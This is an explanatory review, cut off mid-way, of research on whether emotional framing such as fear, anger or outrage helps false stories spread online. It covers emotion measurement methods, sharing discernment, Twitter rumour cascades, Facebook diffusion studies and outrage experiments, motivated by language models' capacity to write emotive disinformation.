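# Does emotional framing make AI-generated disinformation spread further, and should persuasion evaluations score emotion as well as truth?

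## From an emotional message to a shared falsehood: the steps and how each is measured

Emotional framing uses wording or imagery to add an emotional appeal to a claim without changing the claim. Many people believe it helps false stories spread online, because angry or frightened people share things before checking them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, add to this worry because they can write such stories cheaply and in any tone. A message goes through several steps between being written and spreading, and researchers measure each step differently.

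Take an invented example. Someone wants people to think that bread from the fridge damages the liver, which is false, and asks a model for three versions:

- Neutral: "Bread from the fridge damages the liver."
- Fearful: "Think of what went into your children's lunchboxes this morning. Bread from the fridge damages the liver."
- Cheerful: "What a happy excuse for a warm, fresh loaf every day! Bread from the fridge damages the liver."

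The model writes a message, which may or may not stir an emotion in the reader. She believes the claim, doubts it, or never decides. If she shares it, the friends who see it go through the same steps. No step guarantees the next. The reader may feel afraid and still think the claim is nonsense. She may believe it and not share it, or share it without believing it because she finds it funny. Who sees her post also depends partly on the platform's ranking software.

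Studies of spread measure the final outcome, such as the size of a cascade (an original post and all the reposts that descend from it), while many experiments measure only how individual readers respond. Tests of AI models make a similar distinction between propensity, which is how often a model's text uses manipulative cues such as appeals to fear, and efficacy, which is how that text affects people.

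Misinformation, in the broad sense, is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who posts it. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. Some researchers, including Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, use "misinformation" only for falsehoods without any intent to deceive. The broad sense is more convenient here because the text of the bread message is the same whether its inventor posts it as disinformation or a worried parent passes it on by honest mistake.

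The "emotional prompting" in that paper's title refers to the politeness of the request to the model, which Vinay and colleagues varied from "Would you please" to "I do not have time to waste". They did not vary the emotion in the resulting posts, which is what emotional framing concerns. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had models apply emotional framing in four ways: adding a personal story, adding a mental picture, swapping in vivid language, or swapping in loaded words. The lunchbox sentence is a mental picture, and adding it leaves the original claim intact, which is harder to ensure when a model rewrites the claim's own words.

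### Valence, arousal and discrete emotions

Psychologists describe emotions in two main ways. One is to rate them on scales of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activating it is, from calm to excited). The other is to treat emotions such as anger, fear, sadness and joy as separate states, called discrete emotions. In *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion*, Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Summerell (2017) compare this to describing a bird either by its size and the distance it flies or by its species, and either description leaves something out.

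Scoring valence alone is the simplest option, but it groups anger, fear and sadness together as "negative". In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, anxiety-provoking and sad videos received similar median valence ratings. Men rated them 2.44 and 2.52 respectively, and women rated them 2.35 and 2.48. Joyful videos scored 7 or more.

Adding arousal separates sadness from anger and fear. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) placed 27 emotions on these scales, using the vocabulary of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. Anger and fear scored higher on arousal than sadness, but they stayed close to each other because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

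Anger and fear affect people differently, though. Anger mostly moves a person towards its target, while fear tends to move a person away. Anger is also associated with feeling certain and in control, and fear with feeling uncertain and having little control. According to Lerner and Keltner, whose research *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* builds on, this difference is why anger makes people take more risks and fear makes them take fewer.

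Grouping different emotions together can completely hide their effects on sharing. Suppose neutral posts get 20 shares on average, angry posts 30 and sad posts 10. A researcher who combines equal numbers of angry and sad posts as "negative" gets an average of 20, the same as for neutral posts, and concludes that emotion makes no difference.

### Emotion in the text and emotion in the reader

Studies also differ in whose emotion they measure. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, distinguish what an author felt, what the post expresses, what a reader thinks the author felt or expressed, and what the reader feels in response. They collected 7,200 social media posts from the people who had written them, along with the authors' own emotion labels, and asked three readers each to reconstruct the labels for 1,440 of the posts. On a score where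 1 means a perfect match, individual readers' labels averaged 0.47 against the author's and 0.57 against one another's. Readers can therefore agree on a label that is wrong about the author. The study did not cover the reader's own emotion, which matters most for testing the belief that angry or frightened people share more.

When a model writes the text, the starting point is the emotion named in the instruction rather than an author's feeling. The text may not express that emotion, and even if it does, readers may not feel it. Chen and colleagues first had people judge whether a text expressed the emotion the model was supposed to add. The match was poor often enough that, for their main experiment, they asked readers which emotion they felt most strongly instead of relying on the intended one.

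The emotion a message expresses can differ from the emotion its reader feels. In the bread example, the lunchbox message expresses fear, but a reader who recognises a scare tactic may feel annoyed, and one without children may feel nothing. Few collections of text record both emotions. One exception is EmoBank, which *LitArc-Bench* (2026) takes as a precedent. It contains about 10,000 English sentences with separate ratings for the writer's emotion and the reader's.

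### How researchers measure emotion

The oldest automatic method is the word list, or lexicon. Many volunteers or paid workers rate single words for their association with anger, fear, valence and so on, and a program counts the rated words in a text or averages their scores. Mohammad (2020), who built several widely used lists, warns in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* that each entry mainly reflects a word's most common meaning, and that nobody should use the lists to draw conclusions about a single sentence. He also advises writing "the use of anger words grew by 20%" rather than "anger grew by 20%".

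In the bread messages, a word list could easily miss what makes the lunchbox sentence frightening, because the sentence contains no obvious fear word. The word "damages" appears in all three versions and may also pull the score of even the neutral one towards the negative end.

Trained classifiers handle context better. A program learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled, and then labels new ones. What it learns depends on the question those people answered. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues assembled more than 100,000 labelled texts in over 30 languages for the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025). They counted an emotion as present if at least two annotators marked it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, was above 0.5. The labels represent what most people believe the speaker felt. They don't measure the speaker's true emotion or any emotion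 in the reader, as one competing team explains in *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025). Quality also varies widely by language. The best system scored 0.82 out of 1 in English and 0.33 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

Many researchers now skip the training and ask a language model which emotion a text contains. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with human annotators. Three of the four overestimated negative emotion, labelling texts "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. All four models' ratings matched human ratings much better for valence (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect) than for arousal (0.19 to 0.34), which is the scale that separates anger from sadness.

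The models also failed to reproduce the considerable disagreement among human annotators. In the Reddit collection the researchers used, all annotators gave the same label to only 13.6% of comments. A small classifier trained on that collection came about twice as close to the human answers. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap takes such training rather than a bigger model. That conclusion seems stronger than their evidence allows, since all four models were small.

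Results for images look better. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of a standard set of images correlated with average human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, though GPT-4o's ratings varied less than people's did. Good performance on images may not carry over to text, so a study that uses a model as a judge should compare its ratings with people's on the same kind of material the study covers.

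Platform reactions, such as Facebook's "Angry" and "Haha" buttons, come from large numbers of real readers. But they come only from readers who chose to react publicly, using one of a few buttons, and Facebook has no button for fear. A "Haha" can also mean either amusement or contempt. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) compared "Haha" reactions with comments on 10,970 news posts and found a correlation of only 0.43 between the share of "Haha" reactions and the share of comments that took pleasure in someone's misfortune. Earlier work by Tian and colleagues, reviewed in *Measuring the Diversity of Facebook Reactions to Research* (2020), found that reactions and the emojis in comments usually express the same emotion but can differ when people are sarcastic or polite.

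Asking readers what they feel is the last of the five methods and the only one that aims directly at felt emotion, and experiments on framing need it. But Harmon-Jones and colleagues call any such report a "distant proxy" for the emotion itself, partly because people use the same words differently. A question that allows only one answer also misses mixed feelings, which are common according to *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013). For example, a parent might feel both afraid for the children and angry at the bakery.

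### Belief, sharing and discernment

Belief and sharing also need separate questions. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* showed people true and false headlines and randomly assigned each person either to judge whether the claims were accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing the stories online. The second task measures sharing intention, which people can state without sharing anything. In defence of this measure, the paper notes that headlines survey participants say they would share do get more shares on Twitter. This supports comparisons between headlines, but it is weaker support for predicting what any one person will do.

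Asking only about false headlines would not be enough, because a message or a warning can shift people's answers to everything they see. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* gives this as the reason for measuring discernment, the gap between how people treat true items and false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, calculate it from accuracy ratings and keep it apart from general scepticism. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let $T$ be the average rating of true items and $F$ that of false ones:

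$$\text{discernment} = T - F, \qquad \text{scepticism bias} = (1 - T) - F$$

If $T$ is 0.7 and $F$ is 0.4, discernment is 0.3 and the bias is −0.1, a slight lean towards believing things. Now suppose a warning lowers both ratings by 0.2. People believe fewer falsehoods, but discernment is still 0.3, so they are no better at telling true from false. The bias has risen to 0.3, which means they have become more suspicious overall.

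The same subtraction works for sharing, and *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* lists "sharing discernment" as a separate outcome. This measure helps distinguish two effects of emotion that people often confuse, an increase in sharing overall and a larger increase for falsehoods than for truths. To test for the second, a researcher also needs a true claim, such as that bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The table gives invented percentages of readers who share each claim, with two possible outcomes for the fearful wording.

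| Claim | Neutral wording | Fearful wording, outcome A | Fearful wording, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (stale bread) | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| False (liver damage) | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| True minus false | 10 points | 10 points | −5 points |

In outcome A, fear adds 20 points to both claims, so the gap between them doesn't change. Only outcome B fits the idea that fear gives falsehoods a special advantage. But outcome A still does harm, because twice as many people pass on the liver claim. And if people who write falsehoods use fear more often than people who write truths, falsehoods will gain more from it overall, even though fear works equally well for both.

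Many studies report such effects as odds ratios. The odds of sharing are the number of people who share divided by the number who do not. Of 100 readers of the neutral liver claim, 20 share it and 80 do not, so the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. With the fearful wording, the odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean the fearful wording reduced sharing.

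The number of people who shared the claim doubled, although the odds ratio is 2.67. The odds ratio is closer to the ratio of the numbers when sharing is rare. If sharing rises from 10 readers in 1,000 to 20, for example, the odds ratio is 2.02. The same odds ratio can therefore mean quite different changes in a survey, where many people say they would share, and on a platform, where few readers do.

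The choice of scale can even determine whether falsehoods seem to have an advantage. In outcome A, the odds for the true claim rise from 30/70 to 50/50, an odds ratio of about 2.33, compared with 2.67 for the false claim. A researcher who compares odds ratios will report that fear helped the false claim more, while one who subtracts percentages will report that it helped both equally, by 20 percentage points. Both are correct, so it is worth looking for the underlying percentages before comparing studies.

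## True and false rumours on Twitter, 2006 to 2017

Much of the belief that falsehood spreads more than truth comes from one set of Twitter data. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) tracked about 126,000 rumour cascades, which some 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. They found that false stories spread further than true ones, and that people replied to false stories with different emotions than to true ones. Other researchers have since used the same data to ask whether emotion explains the difference in spread.

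To build the collection, Vosoughi and colleagues searched for English-language replies that linked to one of six fact-checking websites, such as Snopes or PolitiFact. They collected the tweet each reply was answering and all its retweets, which together form a cascade, and labelled the cascade true, false or mixed based on the fact-checkers' verdict. The six sites agreed on 95% to 98% of verdicts. The researchers call any checkable claim that spreads a "rumour", even if it is true. A rumour can have many cascades, such as ten if ten people independently tweet that bread from the fridge damages the liver.

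### How far the stories travelled

Size is the number of users in a cascade. Depth is the longest chain of retweets leading away from the original tweet, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one step along the way. Structural virality is the average distance between two users in the cascade. For a cascade $T$ with $n$ users, where $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between users $i$ and $j$, it is

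$$v(T) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

Two invented cascades of five people show how the measures differ. In the first, four people retweet the original poster. In the second, each person retweets the one before.

| Measure | Four people retweet the same poster | Each person retweets the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 | 5 |
| Depth | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum breadth | 4 | 1 |
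| Structural virality | 1.6 | 2 |

False stories scored higher than true ones on all four measures. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true cascade went deeper than 10 steps, but a few false ones went past 19. The gap appeared in every topic and was widest in politics.

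These figures describe the largest cascades, but most of the original tweets in the collection were never retweeted. When DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) returned to the data for *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, they had to exclude 84,221 cascades, about two thirds of the total, for this reason.

People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, followed fewer people, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently. After allowing for such differences between the original posters, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted. They used logistic regression, which works in odds, so the proportion of people retweeting probably differed by somewhat less. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so they did not explain the gap either.

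### What the fact-checkers left out

Fact-checkers have little reason to check a train timetable or an ordinary election result, so a "true" story in this collection is usually one that somebody doubted. A story also entered the collection only if someone replied to it with a link to a fact-check. The finding that the truth rarely reached 1,000 people therefore applies only to true rumours. Plenty of ordinary true news reaches far more people.

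Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016, and three students independently checked the stories it found that no fact-checking site had already covered. The students agreed on 90% of the resulting 13,240 cascades, and the false ones again grew larger, deeper and broader than the true ones. The fact-checkers' choices are therefore unlikely to have created the whole gap. But the program was designed to detect rumours, so the second sample doesn't compare falsehoods with everyday news either.

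### Comparing cascades of the same size

A cascade with many users is usually also deep and broad, so the separate findings on depth, breadth and virality may largely repeat the finding on size. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested this by comparing true and false cascades with the same number of users, and the differences in depth, breadth and virality disappeared.

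Matching on size doesn't always remove such differences. When Juul and Ugander matched cascades of videos, images, news and petitions by size, the differences in shape remained.

Matching cascades by size removes the differences in shape that arise because some cascades are bigger. It holds size fixed, so it cannot remove or explain the difference in size. False stories were still more likely to reach 100 people, as Ugander stresses in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* Juul and Ugander conclude that the main difference is "infectiousness", meaning how readily a story passes from one person to the next. On that view, something about false stories makes people more willing to share them, but the matching does not show whether it is emotion, novelty or something else.

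Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, uses a standard model of epidemics to explain why infectiousness could affect the size of a story's cascades but not their shape. At each step in the model, someone who has the story either passes it to someone new or stops spreading it. Both cascades in the table above need four passes and five stops. A more infectious story is more likely to be passed on, so large cascades become more likely. But among cascades of five people, infectiousness doesn't change how often the first shape occurs compared with the second, because that depends only on who passes the story on and in what order.

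Cascade size is also more trustworthy than shape because it can be counted without reconstructing who retweeted from whom. Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, even if the user saw the story through somebody else's retweet, so Vosoughi and colleagues inferred the likely chains from who followed whom and when each person retweeted. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt 28,062 of the cascades under nine other sets of assumptions, such as giving more weight to recent retweets or to users with many followers. In 122 of 135 comparisons between methods, the distributions of depth, breadth or virality differed significantly. For cascades of more than about 100 users, two reconstructions of the same cascade typically had an overlap below 0.2, where 1 means identical links. Juul and Ugander's finding of no difference in shape has the same problem, since it also relied on inferred chains.

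### How a small difference in sharing adds up

A large gap in cascade size can come from a small difference in how readily people share. Suppose each post leads on average to $R$ further shares, with $R$ below 1. The original post leads to $R$ shares, those lead to $R^2$ more, and so on. Counting the original, the expected size of the cascade is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

If $R$ is 0.80, the average cascade has 5 posts. If a change of wording raises $R$ to 0.88, the average rises to about 8.3. A 10% increase in sharing at each step therefore makes the average cascade 67% larger. The effect gets stronger as $R$ approaches 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the average from 50 posts to 100.

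The example assumes that $R$ is the same for everyone in the chain, including the original poster. It also assumes that there are always new people for the story to reach and that the platform doesn't promote or suppress it as it spreads.

The first assumption fits Twitter poorly. In *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022), a study of true and false retweet cascades, the average cascade had 59.86 tweets, of which 56.67 were retweets that nobody retweeted in turn. Only about three tweets per cascade led to any others, so a few accounts produced nearly all the spread.

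In that situation, small differences add up much less. Suppose the original post gets 50 direct retweets and each retweet leads to only 0.1 more. The expected size is $1 + 50/(1-0.1)$, or about 57. Raising both numbers by 10% gives $1 + 55/(1-0.11)$, or about 63, an increase of only 11%. So if false stories spread mainly through a few widely followed accounts, a large gap in size would need a large difference in how people respond to them, whereas a slight difference could be enough if they pass through long chains of friends.

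### Results from other platforms

The largest comparison since 2024 comes from Facebook, where researchers could see which share button each person had clicked and so had less need to guess how posts passed from one person to the next. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, studied about 1 billion posts that American adults shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Most of their analysis covers the 12.1 million posts with 100 or more shares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these false.

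Misinformation spread more slowly on Facebook, the opposite of the Twitter result. It also had smaller cascades, averaging 682 shares compared with 919 for all posts in this group. However, much of the other content came from Pages, the accounts that celebrities, brands and news outlets use to reach unlimited numbers of followers. Once the researchers controlled for who had posted and for features such as political content, misinformation was associated with larger cascades.

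Misinformation cascades were also deeper and more viral than others of the same size, which conflicts with Juul and Ugander's result. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's rules are the simplest explanation. At the time, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted misinformation but did not penalise ordinary users in the same way. This made friend-to-friend sharing the easiest remaining route, and ordinary users started 89% of the cascades rated false. The researchers could not test this directly, but they note that Facebook later extended the penalty to users, so someone could check whether the pattern changed.

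The comparison group also differs from the one on Twitter. Fact-checkers had rated only about 2,000 of the large Facebook cascades true, so the researchers compared misinformation mostly with posts that nobody had checked. This comes closer to measuring how falsehoods spread relative to everyday content, although some of the unchecked posts must have been false too.

Comparing each person's posts with one another is another way to deal with differences in audience. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) did this with over 10 million posts on seven platforms. On all seven, a user's links to lower-quality news sites attracted more engagement than the same user's links to better ones. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond Twitter and beyond a few popular accounts. But the researchers rated whole news sites, and an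 unreliable site can publish true stories. Engagement is also a broader measure than sharing.

In some communities, false posts do not spread further than true ones overall. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* examined vaccine posts on a Taiwanese forum, where true threads averaged 2.39 reposts and misinformation threads 2.33, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the misinformation, posts that the researchers classed as propaganda had about twice the repost rate of true information, while those they classed as disinformation had about half.

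False content often has an advantage in spreading, but the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the platform and on what researchers compare it with. Results already varied before 2024. On the Chinese platform Weibo, Chuai and Zhao (2020), in *Anger makes fake news viral online*, found that fake news had higher structural virality than true news. In Chile, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content on Twitter drew replies faster, taking 2 hours to reach a size that true content took 6 hours to reach, but true content eventually spread more broadly. An early study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, which Vosoughi and colleagues discuss, found more shares per rumour for true ones.

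### Emotion in the replies

To find out why people might prefer to share false stories, Vosoughi and colleagues first looked at novelty. They compared rumours spread by about 5,000 users with a sample of the tweets those users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from those tweets than true rumours did.

A story can differ from recent tweets without seeming new to its readers, so the researchers also scored the words in replies. They used a list that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions: anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust. For each reply, they calculated the share of emotional words linked to each emotion. Replies to false rumours contained relatively more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The paper's summary also lists fear among the emotions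 that false stories inspired, but anger is not listed for either true or false stories.

The differences in emotion were modest. The researchers measured them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.205 for surprise, so at some score, the proportions of true and false rumours above it differed by 20.5 percentage points. It was 0.102 for disgust and no more than 0.061 for the four emotions that were more common with true stories. True and false rumours differed much more in novelty, for which the statistic was between 0.415 and 0.457. A novel story may well be surprising because it is novel. Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim that novelty or emotion causes people to retweet.

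A difference in replies also doesn't show that emotion affects spread. People might reply to false stories with disgust but share the disgusting ones less than other false stories. To find out, researchers need to compare false rumours that drew different emotions and see which spread further.

### Which emotions went with wider spread

Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*, made this comparison with the same Twitter data. They left out the stories with mixed verdicts, which gave them 82,605 false cascades and 24,409 true ones. They first gave each cascade a sentiment score, the share of positive words minus the share of negative words. For size, their model is in effect

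$$\log(\text{expected size}) = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 f + b_3 (s \times f) + c + r$$

Here $s$ is the cascade's sentiment score, and $f$ is 1 for a false rumour and 0 for a true one. The term $c$ covers the original poster's followers, account age, activity and similar features, and $r$ allows some rumours to spread more than others for reasons outside the model. The effect of more positive sentiment is therefore $b_1$ for true rumours and $b_1 + b_3$ for false ones.

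False rumours spread more widely when their sentiment was more positive, while true rumours spread less widely. An increase of one standard deviation in positive sentiment was associated with cascades that were 61.44% larger, lasted 37.58% longer and had 4.81% higher structural virality for false rumours relative to true ones. The corresponding coefficients on the model's logarithmic scale are about 0.48, 0.32 and 0.05.

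The paper's summary presents the 61.44% as the increase for false rumours themselves, but the results section describes it as a comparison with true rumours, which would make it $b_3$ alone. For example, if $b_1$ were −0.10, an invented value, more positive sentiment would shrink true cascades by about 10% and enlarge false ones by about 46%. The effect on false cascades relative to true ones would still be a 61% increase.

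To analyse the eight emotions, Pröllochs and colleagues replaced sentiment with four scores, each the difference between two emotions that the psychologist Robert Plutchik treated as opposites. They used differences because the eight emotions' shares always add up to 1, so a model cannot estimate all eight separately.

| Pair of emotions | Which one went with wider spread of false rumours, compared with true ones |
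|---|---|
| Anticipation and surprise | Anticipation |
| Anger and fear | Anger |
| Trust and disgust | Trust |
| Joy and sadness | No significant difference |

Surprise, fear and disgust were more common in replies to false rumours, but all three were associated with narrower spread. Anger was more common in replies to true rumours, but false rumours that drew more of it spread further. This gives some support to the idea that anger helps falsehoods spread, but none to the idea that fear does. Trust and anticipation were linked to wider spread as much as anger was, which doesn't fit the belief that falsehoods spread because they make people angry or afraid.

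Anger and fear count against each other in this score, although they are close together on scales of valence and arousal. A cascade with a great deal of both gets the same score as one with neither, so the finding concerns anger relative to fear. None of the scores measure how emotional the replies were overall. A cascade whose replies contain only two emotional words, both angry, scores as high on anger as one with hundreds of angry words and no other emotional words.

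### Why replies and posts can differ

Like Vosoughi and colleagues, Pröllochs and colleagues scored the emotion in replies to the rumours, although the title and summary of their paper suggest that they scored the rumours themselves. If someone posts the cheerful version of the bread claim and readers reply "This is disgusting, stop scaring people", the score reflects disgust and fear even though the post is joyful.

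Replies are an imperfect guide even to readers' feelings. Like Facebook reactions, they come only from people who chose to respond in public, and some of those people may be answering each other. Every cascade in this collection also drew at least one reply linking to a fact-check, so some replies were probably part of arguments about whether the story was true.

The word list also has problems. Among the paper's examples, "police", "law" and "official" count as words of trust, "time" as anticipation and "food" as joy, so a reply such as "The official police report shows this is a lie" would get points for trust. When Pröllochs and colleagues asked people to rate the sentiment and emotions in rumours, the ratings correlated with the word-list scores at only 0.11 for sentiment and 0.13 for emotions. The researchers take these positive correlations as support for the method, but the correlations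 are very weak. Random errors in the scores would usually hide a real pattern, but systematic errors could create a false one, for instance if "trust" partly measures whether a story is about the police.

Timing also makes cause and effect harder to separate. A post's wording exists before anyone shares it, so it can influence how far the post spreads. Replies arrive while the post is spreading, and a rumour might draw angry ones because it has already reached people beyond the poster's friends. Pröllochs and colleagues say that they report associations and do not claim causes, but they also mention an argument that such estimates should resemble causal effects because the tweet comes before the cascade. That argument works for a tweet's wording but not for replies.

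A better test would score the emotion in each post and in its early replies separately, then measure how far the post spreads afterwards. It could show, for example, whether angry posts spread further even when the replies are calm, or whether posts that draw angry replies spread further whatever their own tone.

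## Outrage and anger in the sharing of news on Facebook and Twitter

The Twitter rumours from 2006 to 2017 gave only weak support to the idea that anger helps falsehoods spread, partly because the word list used to measure emotion was so unreliable. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) looked more narrowly at moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, on both Facebook and Twitter. People often express outrage to show loyalty to a group or to take a moral stand, and a false story can serve those purposes as well as a true one.

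The paper combines eight observational studies, covering 1,063,298 Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, with two experiments on 1,475 people. The observational studies form four pairs, each with one study per platform. The first two pairs use articles and news sites posted by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to sow discord in American politics. The third pair compares links to reliable and unreliable sites that the same users shared, and the fourth rates sites on a continuous scale of quality.

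### Outrage at links from unreliable sites

On Facebook, McLoughlin and colleagues counted the Angry reactions to each link. On Twitter, they used a trained classifier to detect outrage in the replies. Links from unreliable sites drew more outrage in all eight studies. These are the Twitter results:

| Links in the study | Odds ratio for outrage in replies |
|---|---|
| Articles posted by the Russian organisation, 2017 | 2.66 |
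| Sites posted by the Russian organisation, 2020–21 | 1.87 |
| Links shared by the same users, 2020–21 | 1.57 |
| Sites rated on a continuous scale, 2020–21 | 1.35 |

If 20% of replies to links from reliable sites expressed outrage, an odds ratio of 1.57 would mean 28% for unreliable sites, and 2.66 would mean 40%. The 1.57 is probably the most informative figure because it compares links shared by the same users. People who follow sharers of unreliable news may be angrier whatever they read, and this comparison removes much of that difference.

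The result also seems fairly specific to outrage. On Facebook, unreliable sites were more strongly associated with Angry reactions than with any other kind, and on Twitter they were more strongly associated with outrage than with negative sentiment in general.

It is less clear what people were outraged about. As with the replies to the Twitter rumours, some of the anger may be at the falsehood, not at the events in the story. McLoughlin and colleagues recognise this possibility, and we can't tell from an Angry reaction which kind of anger it expresses.

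### Classifying the site instead of the article

"Misinformation" in these eight studies means any link to a site that professional raters consider unreliable. McLoughlin and colleagues chose this method because checking articles one by one is expensive and covers only the few stories that fact-checkers select. They also confirmed that these sites were more likely to produce stories that fact-checkers rated false or misleading.

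But when articles are classified by their source, a site's style can look like an effect of falsehood. Suppose an unreliable site publishes ten articles, two of them false, and gives all ten furious headlines. All ten count as misinformation, so misinformation appears to provoke more outrage than reliable news, even though the site's false articles are no more outrageous than its true ones. The studies therefore show that unreliable publishers provoke more outrage, which matters for deciding how to treat those publishers, but they are weaker evidence about false claims.

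In an experiment on climate news with 184 participants, *When Good People Make Fake News Go Viral* found that fake stories made people angrier than real ones. But the study was small and covered only one topic, and in the Twitter rumour data, anger was more common in replies to true rumours.

### Outrage and the number of shares

In the first three pairs of studies, McLoughlin and colleagues found that links that provoked more outrage also got more shares. On Facebook, the coefficient linking Angry reactions to shares averaged 0.59 for unreliable sites and 0.52 for reliable ones, and it was larger for unreliable sites in all three studies. Facebook adds random noise to these data to protect privacy, which prevented a formal test of the difference. On Twitter, the association was stronger for unreliable sites in some studies and for reliable sites in others. The ratios below are best read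 as how many times as many shares a tweet had if its replies contained outrage.

| Twitter study | Reliable sites | Unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|
| Articles posted by the Russian organisation | 2.42 | 3.31 |
| Sites posted by the Russian organisation | 5.39 | 9.05 |
| Links shared by the same users | 10.15 | 6.89 |

In the study that best controls for audience, outrage was more strongly linked to sharing for reliable news than for unreliable news. This fits outcome A in the bread example at least as well as outcome B. In outcome A, emotion increases sharing without giving falsehoods an advantage.

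The size of these ratios should also be treated with caution, because a widely shared tweet gets more replies and so has more chances of attracting an outraged one. If 1 reply in 20 is outraged whatever the tweet says, a tweet with 2 replies has about a 10% chance of getting at least one outraged reply, and a tweet with 60 replies has about a 95% chance. Outrage would then seem to predict sharing strongly even if it had no effect on sharing. The Facebook result is less prone to this problem because it held after the researchers controlled for audience size.

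### Sharing without reading

Facebook's data also include how often people shared a link without opening it, which McLoughlin and colleagues treat as a rough sign that accuracy was not the person's main concern. Links with more Angry reactions had more unread shares. This relationship was stronger for unreliable sites, but only slightly in two of the three studies (0.33 against 0.31, and 0.31 against 0.30).

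The effects were similar for every kind of reaction, including happy ones. Sharing without reading therefore seems to be linked to emotional news in general, and these results give no reason to single out outrage.

Even that conclusion depends on the researchers' choice of measure, the number of unread shares, which tends to rise whenever total shares rise. If one link gets 100 shares and another 200, and 60% of each link's shares are unread, the second has twice as many unread shares although the people who shared it were no more careless. The coefficients for unread shares from unreliable sites were smaller than those for all shares (0.63 against 0.87 in the first study), though the two may not be on the same scale. The proportion of shares that were unread would be a better measure of carelessness.

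### Outrageous headlines in an experiment

For the experiments, McLoughlin and colleagues used headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had individually rated true or false. They tested the headlines beforehand to find ones that provoked a lot of outrage or very little. Each participant saw 20 of them. One group of 730 people said how likely they were to share each headline, and another of 745 judged its accuracy.

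People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, with a coefficient of 0.25. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines, with an estimated difference of −0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.31). (The manuscript gives a p-value of 0.09 for this difference, which can't be right for an interval centred almost on zero.) The interval is wide compared with the main effect of 0.25, so a fairly large difference in either direction remains possible.

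Outrage also made no detectable difference to discernment. People rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones by a similar margin whether or not the headlines were outrageous. This estimate is also imprecise (0.15, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.68), so the experiment can't rule out that outrage makes people moderately worse at spotting falsehoods.

McLoughlin and colleagues present the experiments as evidence that outrage causes sharing, but the outrageous headlines told different stories from the calm ones. People may share a story about a cruel official more than one about a lost parrot because it is more surprising or more important. Testing emotional framing would require an angry and a neutral version of the same claim.

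If outrage increases sharing without changing what people believe, reminders to think about accuracy may not help much. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people can excuse sharing an outrageous falsehood by saying it would be outrageous "if true". Asking people to think about morality may work better for those who share stories they know to be false. Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026), in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, found that moral deliberation made people less willing to share headlines they recognised as fake.

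### The dispute over moral-emotional words

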